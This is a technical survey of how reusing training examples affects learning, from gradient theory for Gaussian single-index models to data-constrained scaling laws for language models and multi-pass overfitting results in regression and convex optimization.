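In the one-pass gradient, $y\,\sigma'(w\cdot x)\,x$, the label appears only as a multiplier. A method that uses labels only in this way can learn from the average of $y$ times some function of $x$, but not from averages involving $y^2$ or $y^3$. According to *Computational-Statistical Gaps in Gaussian Single-Index Models* (Damian, Pillaud-Vivien and colleagues, 2024), such methods need at least about $d^{k/2}$ examples for $k\ge2$, and one-pass training on a suitably smoothed loss achieves that rate.

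A second step on the same example removes the restriction. The derivation comes from Arnaboldi, Dandi and colleagues (2024), in *Repetita Iuvant*. Take one gradient step of size $\rho/d$ on the example $(x,y)$, where $\rho$ is a constant, and look at the neuron's input on that example afterwards:

$$\tilde w=w+\frac{\rho}{d}\,y\,\sigma'(w\cdot x)\,x,\qquad \tilde w\cdot x=w\cdot x+\frac{\rho}{d}\,|x|^2\,y\,\sigma'(w\cdot x)\approx w\cdot x+\rho\,y\,\sigma'(w\cdot x).$$

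The last step uses $|x|^2\approx d$. Suppose $d=1{,}000$, $\rho=1$, $y=2$ and $\sigma'=1$. The weights move by $0.002\,x$, a distance of about 0.06, and the alignment with $u$ changes by about 0.002. The neuron's input changes by 2, which equals the label, on the example just used, but by only about 0.06 on a different example, because two random inputs are nearly perpendicular.

The label now sits inside the activation function. With $q=w\cdot x$, the gradient for the second step has the multiplier

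$$y\,\sigma'\bigl(q+\rho\,y\,\sigma'(q)\bigr)=y\,\sigma'(q)+\rho\,y^2\,\sigma'(q)\,\sigma''(q)+\frac{\rho^2}{2}\,y^3\,\sigma'(q)^2\,\sigma'''(q)+\dots$$

The second step also trains on the square of the label, its cube and higher powers, and these can have a lower information exponent than the label.

### The target $z^3-3z$

For standard normal $z$, the averages of $z^2$, $z^4$, $z^6$, $z^8$ and $z^{10}$ are 1, 3, 15, 105 and 945. With $y=H_3(z)=z^3-3z$, the linear part of the label is

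$$\mathbb E[y\,z]=3-3=0.$$

The quadratic part is zero because $y$ is odd, and $\mathbb E[y\,H_3]=6$, so the exponent is 3. For the square of the label, $\mathbb E[y^2]=15-18+9=6$ and $\mathbb E[y^2z^2]=105-90+27=42$. Hence

$$\mathbb E\bigl[y^2(z^2-1)\bigr]=42-6=36,$$

and $y^2$ has exponent 2. The cube has exponent 1:

$$\mathbb E[y^3z]=945-9\cdot105+27\cdot15-27\cdot3=324.$$

The label is negative for $z$ between 0 and 1.73 and positive for larger $z$, and in the average of $y\,z$ these two regions cancel exactly. Cubing the label breaks the cancellation because it gives more weight to the largest values. The label is $-2$ at $z=1$ and 18 at $z=3$, while the cubes are $-8$ and 5,832. The outer region therefore outweighs the inner one, and the average points along $u$.

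The cube pushes towards $u$ even when the alignment is zero, so gradient descent no longer starts in a flat region. With $d=1{,}000$, the number of examples required falls from about a million to the order of $d$, up to logarithms. The theory doesn't give the constant factor, so this could mean several thousand examples.

### Theorems and simulations for two steps

Arnaboldi and colleagues prove this for training that takes one example at a time, computes the gradient after a trial step on that example, and then moves to the next. Weak recovery takes order $d$ examples if some polynomial of the label has a linear part, and at most order $d\log^2d$ if none does but some polynomial has a quadratic part. Every polynomial target falls into one of these cases, and only the even ones, with $\varphi(-z)=\varphi(z)$, fall into the second. A single neuron succeeds from about half of the random starts,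 so success is very likely with several neurons.

The proof needs separate step sizes for the trial step and the actual update. It also uses the correlation loss, weights of fixed length, and an activation function for which certain averages are not zero. For smooth activations other than polynomials, adding almost any fixed bias ensures this. The simulations used ReLU. For the target $H_3$, the two-step method took order $d$ steps and ordinary one-pass training took order $d^2$. For $H_4$, they took order $d\log d$ and $d^3$ steps.

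*The Benefits of Reusing Batches for Gradient Descent in Two-Layer Networks* (Dandi, Troiani and colleagues, 2024) studies full-batch gradient descent on the squared error, where the number of examples is proportional to $d$ and only the input weights train. After the first step, the weights may have no alignment with $u$. But each example has changed the neuron's input on itself by an amount that depends on its label, which Dandi and colleagues call hidden progress. The other examples add random changes of about the same size, which blur this dependence without removing it. The second step, on the same examples, turns this dependence into alignment.

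They proved that two steps are enough for weak recovery whenever some polynomial of the label has a linear part, and that no fixed number of steps is enough if no smooth function of the label has one. The first result disproved a conjecture by Abbe and colleagues that reusing examples could not do better than $d^{k/2}$.

They tested the theorem with $d=5{,}000$ and 15,000 examples, averaging over 32 runs:

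- For the target $\tanh(z)$, which has exponent 1, both reused and fresh batches led to alignment.
- For $H_3$, gradient descent on the same batch was aligned after two steps. The run with a new batch at every step learned nothing, although it had seen twice as many examples.
- For $H_4$, neither run gained any alignment.

For $H_3$, the reused-data run is ahead of the single-pass run, the reverse of their usual ranking. It is ahead because its gradients differ from the population gradient, which is almost zero at the start.

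The result for $H_4$ holds because $H_4$ is even, so $z$ and $-z$ get the same label and $\mathbb E[F(y)\,z]=0$ for every function $F$. Only a quadratic part can help, and it multiplies the existing alignment. Growing the alignment from $1/\sqrt d$ to a constant therefore takes on the order of $\log d$ steps rather than two.

### Targets that stay hard

Damian and colleagues define the generative exponent $k^*$ as the lowest information exponent that can be reached by transforming the labels. It is never larger than the information exponent of the original labels, and it is at most 2 for every polynomial.

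For some targets, no transformation of the label helps. One example is $y=z^2\exp(-z^2)$, which has a generative exponent of 4. A label of 0.2 means that $z^2$ is either 0.26, with probability 68%, or 2.54, with probability 32%. The average of $z^2$ is then 1, the same as without the label, and this is true for every label the target can produce. Therefore neither the label nor any function of it carries linear or quadratic information about $z$. The target is symmetric in $z$, so there is no third-degree information either, and the fourth degree is the lowest at which the label is informative.

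Damian and colleagues show that two broad classes of efficient algorithms need about $d^{k^*/2}$ examples when $k^*$ is above 2. Algorithms in the first class access the data only through noisy averages. Those in the second compute low-degree polynomials of the data, and researchers widely conjecture that they are as powerful as any efficient algorithm on problems like this one. Algebraic methods can learn some noiseless targets with periodic structure from fewer examples by exploiting the pattern.

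They also give an algorithm that reaches the limit by transforming the labels, combining the examples into a matrix whose leading eigenvector points roughly along $u$, and refining that estimate. A brute-force search over all directions would need only order $d$ examples but an impractical amount of computation.

The table leaves out constants and logarithms. The column for two steps uses the rate $d^{\max(k^*-1,1)}$.

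| Target | Information exponent | Generative exponent | One pass | Two steps on each example | Efficient algorithm that reaches the limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $\max(z,0)$ | 1 | 1 | $d$ | $d$ | $d$ |
| $z^2$ | 2 | 2 | $d$ | $d$ | $d$ |
| $z^3-3z$ | 3 | 1 | $d^2$ | $d$ | $d$ |
| $H_4(z)$ | 4 | 2 | $d^3$ | $d$ | $d$ |
| $z^2\exp(-z^2)$ | 4 | 4 | $d^3$ | $d^3$ | $d^2$ |

A second step on the same examples does not help with the last target, or with the sign of $z_1z_2z_3$, where the label depends on three hidden directions. In simulations by Arnaboldi and colleagues, two-step training did not learn this sign target in nearly linear time. When they added $H_2(z_1)$ to the target, the network learned the direction of $z_1$ first, which then allowed it to learn the other two, all in order $d\log d$ steps.

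The exponent alone can also be a poor guide when there are several hidden directions. *Learning Orthogonal Multi-Index Models* (Ren and Lee, 2025) considers a sum of $P$ functions of the same shape, one along each of $P$ perpendicular directions. If each function is $H_2$, the sum stays the same when the directions are rotated within the subspace they span, so training can find that subspace but not the individual directions. Adding a term of higher degree $L$ to each function makes the directions learnable, although the exponent is still 2. One-pass training first finds the subspace and then searches only inside it, using about $dP^{L-1}$ examples. Without the $H_2$ term it would need about $Pd^{L-1}$. With $d=1{,}000$, $P=10$ and $L=4$, the two counts are one million and ten billion.

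### The first step must be large enough

Full-batch gradient flow reuses every example at every moment, yet the best known bounds on the number of examples it needs still depend on the information exponent. In *From Information to Generative Exponent*, Tsiolis, Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu (2025) start from this puzzle and show that the size of the trial step matters as much as the repetition. In the expansion above, the $y^2$ term carries a factor $\rho$ and the $y^3$ term a factor $\rho^2$. A smaller factor weakens the signal while the noise stays the same, and a signal $\rho$ times as strong needs $1/\rho^2$ times as many examples.

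Let $p_i$ be the information exponent of $y^i$. They prove that weak recovery takes, up to logarithms,

$$\min_i\;\rho^{-2(i-1)}\,d^{\max(p_i-1,\,1)}$$

examples, for $\rho$ up to order 1. The theorem assumes a polynomial activation function and requires the dominant term to push towards $u$, not away from it. For the target $z^3-3z$, the exponents are $p_1=3$, $p_2=2$ and $p_3=1$, so the number is the smaller of $d^2$ and $d/\rho^2$. With $d=1{,}000$ and constants left out, that is 1,000 examples at $\rho=1$ and 100,000 at $\rho=0.1$. At $\rho=0.03$ or below it is a million, the same as for a single pass.

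Tsiolis and colleagues also get the effect without a second step on the input weights. Their method updates the output weight on an example, then uses the new value in the gradient for the input weights, which puts $y^2$ into that gradient. In a simulation with $d=50$ and the target $H_3$, the number of examples needed did not depend on the output layer's step size below a threshold, and above it fell as one over the step size squared.

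It is still open whether full-batch gradient flow, where each step is infinitely small, can benefit in the same way, though Dandi and colleagues expect that it does. A rough estimate supports this when $n$ is proportional to $d$. In a unit of time, each example changes the neuron's input on that same example by about $|x|^2/n\approx d/n$ times its label, and these changes add up. The total reaches order 1 by about $t=3$ when $n=3d$, but would take a time of order $d$ when $n=d^2$. This is not a proof, because the other examples also move the weights.

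### Even targets and full batches

Training with a second step on each example works like one-pass training with a different loss. Kovačević, Ji and colleagues (*Full-Batch Gradient Descent Outperforms One-Pass SGD*, 2026) therefore ask whether reuse has any benefit that changing the labels or the loss cannot provide. They study targets with a generative exponent of 2. One-pass training needs $d\log d$ examples for these targets, and transforming the labels cannot remove the factor $\log d$.

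Their model is a single neuron with the same activation as the target, trained on $n$ noiseless examples with Gaussian inputs. In the first setting, the weights keep length 1 and follow gradient flow on the correlation loss over the whole training set. For the target $z^2$, this gives no improvement: if $n$ is much smaller than $d\log d$, the final alignment goes to zero as $d$ grows. The flow turns the weights towards the leading eigenvector of the matrix

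$$A=\frac2n\sum_{i=1}^n y_i\,x_ix_i^\top .$$

On infinite data, $A$ has eigenvalue 6 along $u$ and 2 in every other direction. On finite data, a single example with a large label can produce an eigenvalue larger than 6 along its input. With $d=1{,}000$ and $n=3{,}000$, the largest label is typically about 13, and that example alone contributes about $2\times13\times1{,}000/3{,}000=8.7$ to the eigenvalue.

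Flattening the target removes these outliers. Kovačević and colleagues replace $z^2$ with a function that equals $z^2$ while $z^2$ is below a cutoff $M$ and then levels off smoothly at a constant. If $M$ is a large enough constant, $d$ is large and $n\ge CM^4d$, then with high probability the final alignment is at least

$$1-C\Bigl(e^{-M/2}+(d/n)^{1/5}\Bigr),$$

where $C$ is an unspecified constant. So order $d$ examples are enough for weak recovery. One-pass training on the same flattened target still needs order $d\log d$, by the lower bound of Ben Arous and colleagues, which holds for step sizes up to order $1/d$.

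The difference comes from how the alignment grows. When the exponent is 2, each stretch of training multiplies the alignment by a constant factor, so it takes order $\log d$ stretches to grow from $1/\sqrt d$ to a constant. A single pass uses order $d$ new examples for each stretch, while full-batch descent reuses the same ones, which saves only a factor of order $\log d$. The natural logarithm of $d$ is 6.9 for $d=1{,}000$ and 13.8 for a million, and the unknown constants could easily outweigh the saving at practical sizes.

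In simulations with $M=8$, the number of examples per dimension needed for a given alignment grew like $\log d$ for the plain quadratic. For the flattened quadratic, the curves for different $d$ nearly coincided.

That result puts no limit on the training time, so Kovačević and colleagues also analyse ordinary gradient descent on the squared error, without fixing the length of the weights. The target is again a quadratic cut off at $M$, and the weights start in a random direction with length $d^{-15}$. With $n\ge CM^4d$ and a step size of at most order $1/M^2$, the weights come close to $u$ or $-u$ after order $\log d$ steps. The remaining error then shrinks by a constant factor per step. Reusing a number of examples proportional to $d$ is therefore enough for strong recovery.

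### From a direction to a low test error

Most of these theorems guarantee only weak recovery, and a network with an alignment of 0.1 can still have a test error close to its starting value. Dandi and colleagues point out that after weak recovery, order $d$ additional examples bring the error down to any chosen level, either through further one-pass training or by training the output weights on a new batch. Tsiolis and colleagues reach the same conclusion, up to logarithmic factors, by continuing until the alignment is close to 1 and then fitting the output weights with ridge regression. Both guarantees for the final error depend on training in separate stages, partly on new examples, so they do not cover training all of a network's weights for many epochs on one fixed set.

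Label noise could matter more over such a long run. Arnaboldi and colleagues, Dandi and colleagues, and Kovačević and colleagues all assume exact labels in their main results. In Montanari and Urbani's calculations with noisy labels, a network that had found the hidden direction gradually lost it as it fitted the noise. Reusing examples can therefore help a network find a direction faster but later make the network lose it, unless training stops in between.

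The largest gains also depend on exact cancellations under Gaussian inputs. The target $z^3-2.9z$ differs little from $z^3-3z$, but $\mathbb E[y\,z]=0.1$, so its information exponent is 1. Ignoring constants, this linear part reduces the one-pass requirement to about $d/0.1^2$, or 100,000 examples for $d=1{,}000$, instead of the million needed for $z^3-3z$. Reuse would still help, but by a factor that stays fixed as $d$ grows. If the target has a noticeable linear part, a single pass doesn't start in a flat region where it could get stuck.

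Arnaboldi and colleagues note that image collections such as CIFAR contain near-duplicates, and Dandi and colleagues expect even a single pass over such data to behave partly like repeated training. The simulations described here do not test that expectation because they all use independent Gaussian inputs.

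## How much is a repeated example worth compared with a new one?

Theorems about reused examples usually leave out constant factors, so they don't show whether a second pass over a dataset is worth 90% or 10% of a pass over new data. Developers of language models need that number. Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-training under infinite compute*, cite estimates that each year the amount of web text grows by about 3% and the computing power used for pretraining grows fourfold.

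### Effective data

In *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023), Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues trained more than 400 transformers with 10 million to 9 billion weights on web text. In one set of runs, they fixed model size and the total number of training tokens, and varied how many of those tokens were distinct. A model with 8.7 billion weights that went through 44 billion tokens four times ended with a loss only 0.5% higher than the same model trained once on 178 billion. Models with 4.2 billion weights scored about the same on 19 language tasks whether they saw their text once or four times. With many more epochs the results got worse, and in runs of 44 epochs the loss rose partway through training.

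To put a value on the repeats, they started from the Chinchilla scaling law, which Hoffmann and colleagues published in 2022 for training on text that never repeats:

$$L=E+\frac{A}{p^{\alpha}}+\frac{B}{D^{\beta}}.$$

Here $L$ is the test loss, $p$ the number of weights and $D$ the number of training tokens. $E$ is the loss that remains however large $p$ and $D$ become, and the other constants come from fitting the formula to many training runs. Now let $n$ be the number of distinct tokens and $K$ the number of epochs. Muennighoff and colleagues assume that each repeat of the text is worth a fixed fraction of the one before. Adding up this shrinking series gives, to a good approximation, the effective data

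$$n_{\text{eff}}=n\Bigl[1+r\bigl(1-e^{-(K-1)/r}\bigr)\Bigr],$$

which takes the place of $D$ in the law. Their runs gave $r\approx15$. Two epochs then count as 1.97 passes over new text, four as 3.72 and 16 as 10.5. No number of epochs can count as more than 16.

In this formula, another epoch always lowers the predicted loss a little. Muennighoff and colleagues acknowledge that the formula does not account for runs in which too many epochs or weights raised the loss, though they expected suitable regularisation to prevent such rises.

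### A law in which repetition can hurt

Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*, count every repeated token at full value and then add a separate penalty for overfitting:

$$L=E+\frac{A}{p^{\alpha}}+\frac{B}{(nK)^{\beta}}+c\,(K-1)\,\frac pn .$$

With one epoch the penalty is zero and the Chinchilla law returns. This version has one new constant, $c$. A version with four constants fits better, and its fitted penalty is

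$$3.27\times10^{-7}\;\frac{(K-1)^{1.675}\;p^{1.345}}{n^{0.855}}.$$

Doubling the number of repeats multiplies the penalty by 3.2, and doubling the size of the model multiplies it by 2.5.

They fitted the Chinchilla part to 60 single-epoch runs, with models of 15 million to 1 billion weights, and the penalty to 81 runs of 2 to 16 epochs. On the runs with repeated data, the effective-data formula explained 58% of the variation in loss, the one-constant penalty 95% and the four-constant penalty 99%. On the runs that Muennighoff and colleagues had published, the penalty explained 94% to 96% and the full effective-data law 87%.

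For a model with 250 million weights and 200 million distinct tokens, the floor $E$ and the model-size term in the fitted law add up to 2.49, whatever the number of epochs. The table gives the rest, using the four-constant penalty. For comparison, the last column uses the effective-data formula with $r=7.75$, the value that fits these runs best.

| Epochs | Data term | Penalty | Predicted loss | Predicted loss, effective data |
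|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.406 | 0 | 3.90 | 3.90 |
| 2 | 1.046 | 0.005 | 3.55 | 3.55 |
| 4 | 0.777 | 0.033 | 3.30 | 3.32 |
| 8 | 0.578 | 0.135 | 3.21 | 3.17 |
| 12 | 0.486 | 0.288 | 3.27 | 3.11 |
| 16 | 0.430 | 0.484 | 3.41 | 3.08 |

The two formulas nearly agree up to four epochs, which is why the earlier one looked adequate. Under the additive law, it is best to stop at about eight epochs, while the effective-data formula predicts that training longer still helps.

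### Larger models or more epochs?

Training takes about $6pnK$ arithmetic operations, so for a given dataset a developer can use the same amount of computation to train a larger model or to train for more epochs. In the example, 16 epochs of the 250-million-weight model take as much computation as four epochs of a model with 1 billion weights. The law predicts a loss of 3.41 for the small model and 3.26 for the large one. So beyond a certain amount of computation, Lovelace and colleagues recommend larger models and fewer epochs. But the small model reaches 3.21 after eight epochs, with half the computation. For 200 million tokens, the fitted law gives no loss below about 3.2 at any model size or number of epochs, because the amount of data limits the loss.

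They tested the laws by training the model that each one recommended for 500 million tokens and $2\times10^{19}$ operations, then measuring its perplexity (the exponential of the loss, so lower is better). The Chinchilla law, which treats repeats as new text, recommends 700 million weights and 10 epochs, which gave a perplexity of 20.4. Muennighoff and colleagues' law recommends 950 million weights and 7 epochs, which gave 19.3. The additive law recommends 2.2 billion weights and 3 epochs, which gave 17.7, although that model was about twice as large as any in the fit.

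This contradicts Muennighoff and colleagues, who advised raising the number of epochs slightly faster than the number of weights. Lovelace and colleagues trace the disagreement to the older law's constants, which Muennighoff and colleagues had taken from Chinchilla, and so from other people's runs. Those constants explained only 71% of the variation in Muennighoff and colleagues' own single-epoch losses. Refitted constants explain 99%, and with them the same effective-data law also implies that larger models and fewer epochs are better.

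### Reading the value off measured curves

Both laws depend on a fitted formula. *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?* measures the value of a repeat without one, by training models of each size on new text and finding how much of it gives the same loss as training on repeated text. If two epochs over 100 million tokens match one epoch over 190 million new ones, each repeated token is worth 0.9 of a new one.

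For models of 23 to 361 million weights trained on web text, a token in the second epoch was worth 0.87 to 1.02 times as much as a new one. The average value of a repeated token fell to half that of a new one after four or five epochs in runs with up to 20 training tokens per weight, counting repeats, and after about ten epochs in runs with 300. This point hardly depended on the size of the model. About a quarter of the repeated runs that could be compared with a single-epoch run on the same distinct text ended with a higher loss than that run. No effective-data formula can produce this result, because effective data never falls below $n$.

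The extra loss compared with fresh data was almost proportional to $(K-1)p/n$, the same combination as in the simplest additive penalty. This explains why studies disagree on whether larger models tolerate less repetition. When the text was fixed at a billion tokens, the best number of epochs fell from 15 for a model with 127 million weights to fewer than 4 for one with 2 billion. When the text grew in proportion to the model, at 2.5 distinct tokens per weight, it stayed near four for every model size from 23 million to 1.2 billion weights.

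The advice on model size differs a little from Lovelace and colleagues'. As compute increases from a small amount, a developer with 500 million tokens should enlarge both the model and the number of epochs, up to about 164 million weights and 5.3 epochs. Beyond that point, more compute raises the predicted loss within the range of sizes tested. Lovelace and colleagues' advice applies mostly beyond the same point, to models with fewer than five training tokens per weight.

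The order of the repeats also matters. Training on each chunk of text many times in a row before moving to the next raised the loss by up to 0.46 bits per byte, while shuffling the chunks within each epoch changed it by less than 0.01. Repeating chunks in a row also nearly closed the generalisation gap, the difference between the loss on seen and unseen text, even though it made the model worse.

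Randomly splitting a text into different tokens each time it is repeated works like cropping and flipping images. It raised the loss by 0.021 bits per byte when the text appeared once and lowered it by 0.154 after 16 epochs. Repetition does more harm when training on code than on prose. After 16 epochs, a small model trained on code was 0.16 bits per byte above its lowest loss, while one trained on books was still at its lowest loss.

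### What weight decay recovers

None of those runs used weight decay, the counterpart of the ridge penalty in linear regression. Lovelace and colleagues found that raising its strength from the usual 0.1 to 1.0 cut the overfitting constant $c$ by about 70%, and a strength of 3.0 cut it by a factor of 29. Switching from general web text to filtered educational text changed it by only 5%.

Strong weight decay raises the floor $E$ from 1.84 to 2.05 at a strength of 1.0 and to 2.79 at 3.0, so it helps only when data are scarce relative to compute. With 250 million tokens and the usual strength, tripling the compute from $3\times10^{18}$ to $10^{19}$ operations barely lowered the perplexity, from 23.4 to 23.1. With strong weight decay, the same increase lowered the perplexity from 22.9 to 20.3, and the better run used a smaller model for more epochs (1 billion weights and six epochs, against 3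 billion and two).

Kim and colleagues trained models on only 200 million tokens, with no limit on compute. With ordinary settings, a model with 1.4 billion weights did worse than one with 600 million, even with the number of epochs tuned for each. They then tuned weight decay, step size and epochs together for every model size. The best weight decay rose with model size, reaching 3.2 for the two largest models, about 30 times the usual value. With this tuning, loss fell steadily as the models grew. Similarly, in linear regression, the peak in test error at $n=d$ disappears once the ridge penalty is tuned.

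The regularised model with 1.4 billion weights did as well as the ordinary recipe would with about 2.1 times as much text. An ensemble of five such models raised this to 3.75 times. Kim and colleagues also extrapolate to infinitely many, infinitely large models and get 5.17 times, but this estimate depends on several successive curve fits. An ensemble of three models with 300 million weights each beat the extrapolated limit of a single ever-larger model. This is surprising because, in the random feature theory, an infinite ensemble at best matches an infinitely wide network. Kim and colleagues suggest that separately trained networks learn different features of the same text, which a theory with fixed features cannot capture.

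Some of the compute needed to run an ensemble can be avoided. In one experiment, an ensemble of eight models with 300 million weights each generated new text, and a single model of the same size as each of them was trained on a mixture of that text and the original. It kept 83% of the ensemble's improvement.

In a further experiment, Kim and colleagues continued training an existing 3-billion-weight model on mathematical text. An ensemble of eight such models, each trained for several epochs on 4 billion tokens, averaged 40.6% on three mathematics tests, against 39.2% for a single model trained on all 73 billion tokens. This comparison makes repetition look more valuable than it was. Smaller batches, which the run on 73 billion tokens did not use, accounted for about 3.9 points of the ensemble's gain over ordinary training on the 4 billion tokens. Repetition itself added only 1.3 points,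 and weight decay did not help.

### Why several passes help in linear regression

The random feature model from the section on scaling laws shows why a second pass can be nearly as good as new data. Mode $k$ of its input has eigenvalue $k^{-b}$ and contributes $k^{-a}$ to the variance of the target. Pillaud-Vivien, Rudi and Bach proved in 2018 that several passes reach the best possible error rate on a class of hard linear regression problems where one pass does not. *Improved Scaling Laws in Linear Regression via Data Reuse* extends this result to a model with $m$ random features.

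The main theorem assumes Gaussian inputs, label noise of variance 1 and $b\ge a>1$. Under this last condition, the target's weights do not shrink in the later modes, and grow if $b>a$, so much of the target sits where learning is slow. Each step uses one example drawn at random from the $n$ available. Leaving out logarithms, the excess error after $T$ steps is of order

$$m^{-(a-1)}+T^{-(a-1)/b}\qquad\text{for } T\le n^{b/a}.$$

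The number of distinct examples does not appear in the error, only in the limit on $T$. Up to a constant factor, $K$ passes over $n$ examples are therefore as good as one pass over $Kn$ new ones, as long as $K$ is at most $n^{b/a-1}$. This maximum is also the best number of passes. If $m$ is large, it gives an error of order $n^{-(a-1)/a}$, compared with $n^{-(a-1)/b}$ for one pass.

This happens because one pass stops before it has learned the slow modes. Let $b=2$, $a=1.5$ and $n=10{,}000$, and ignore constant factors. Mode $k$ takes about $k^2$ steps to learn, since much larger steps would make training unstable, so one pass learns the first 100 modes. The remaining modes leave an error of about 0.20, the sum of $k^{-1.5}$ beyond $k=100$. Fitting $j$ modes to noisy labels adds an error of about $j/n$, which is only 0.01 for 100 modes, so the data could support many more modes than one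 pass has time to learn.

The total error is lowest when the model has learned about $n^{1/a}=464$ modes, where the missing part is 0.09 and the fitted noise 0.05. Learning them takes about 215,000 steps, or $n^{1/3}=21.5$ passes. After 100 passes the model has learned 1,000 modes, the missing part has shrunk to 0.06 and the fitted noise has grown to 0.10, so the total is somewhat higher. In simulations with these exponents, the error fell at close to the predicted rates, $n^{-0.25}$ for one pass and $n^{-0.33}$ for several. At the predicted rates, halving the error takes 16 times as many examples with one pass and eight times as many with the best number of passes.

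For easier targets, with $a$ between $b$ and $b+1$, one pass with a well-chosen step size already reaches the better rate. The earlier example with $a=1.5$ and $b=1.25$ is such a target, and reuse improved its exponent from 0.4 to 0.5 only because its labels had no noise.

### A problem where the second pass does the damage

Too many passes harm linear regression only gradually, but *Rapid Overfitting of Multi-Pass Stochastic Gradient Descent in Stochastic Convex Optimization* (Vansover-Hager, Koren and Livni, 2025) proves that the harm can be rapid in other convex problems. The result assumes that the loss on every example is a convex function of the weights, that its slope never exceeds a fixed limit, and that the weights stay inside a ball. Under these conditions, one pass with a step size $\eta$ of order $1/\sqrt n$ brings the population risk within order $1/\sqrt n$ of the best possible,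 and no method can guarantee a better rate.

They construct a problem on which the same algorithm, with the same step size, can have an excess risk of order 1 after just one more pass. From the end of the second pass onwards, the worst-case excess risk after $T$ steps is of order

$$\eta\sqrt T+\frac1{\eta T},$$

up to a maximum of order 1, as long as the number of passes is at most $n$. With $\eta=1/\sqrt n$ and $T=2n$, the first term is already above 1. Smaller steps reduce the damage, but for two passes the best choice, $\eta$ of order $n^{-3/4}$, still leaves an error of order $n^{-1/4}$. For 10,000 examples that is 0.1, against 0.01 after a single pass. Getting back to $1/\sqrt n$ takes about $n$ passes with steps of order $n^{-3/2}$.

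The construction starts with more than $2^n$ possible directions for the weights. Each example contains a random half of them, and its loss is high when the weights point along any direction it contains. There are so many directions that, with probability at least one half, at least one appears in none of the $n$ examples. Weights along that direction fit the training set perfectly but do badly on half of all new examples.

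During the first pass the weights barely move, but tiny changes in them record which examples have come up. Once every example has been recorded, a second term in the loss moves the weights towards the missing direction. The first pass is safe because the missing direction cannot be identified until the algorithm has processed every example.

The order-1 lower bound on the damage has a very small constant. In the proof for 34 or more passes, the guaranteed excess is at most about 0.00004. If the single-pass error is exactly $1/\sqrt n$, the guaranteed damage exceeds it only when $n$ is above about 570 million. Vansover-Hager and colleagues were trying to establish the rate, not the constant, so the true damage may be much larger.

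### Which result is closer to practice?

The two results differ mainly in the smoothness of the loss. Squared error is smooth, but the worst-case loss has kinks where a tiny change in the weights can send the gradient in a very different direction, and the construction depends on these jumps. For smooth convex losses, the known stability bounds lack the $\eta\sqrt T$ term and limit the gap between training and test error to order $\eta T/n$, which is $4/\sqrt n$ for four passes with $\eta=1/\sqrt n$. The exact rate at which repeated passes hurt in the smooth case is still open.

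The worst-case result also uses different data. Its distribution of examples is designed to make the algorithm fail, whereas the regression theorem assumes Gaussian inputs whose covariance eigenvalues fall as a power law, as they roughly do in much real data. The number of weights does not distinguish the worst case from Kim and colleagues' largest model, because both have far more weights than examples. The worst-case construction uses about 500 weights per example, and the model had nearly 30,000 per training sequence of 4,096 tokens.

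Neither theorem covers transformers, whose loss is not convex, but the measurements are closer to the linear regression result. For language models, a second epoch is worth nearly as much as new text, whereas it would be the dangerous one if the worst case were typical.

Linear regression describes the later epochs less accurately. Its fitted noise grows with the number of passes $K$ as $K^{1/b}$, slower than linearly, while the penalty Lovelace and colleagues measured grows roughly as $K^{1.7}$. This gap may arise because a transformer keeps adapting its features to the repeated text, which a model with fixed features cannot do.
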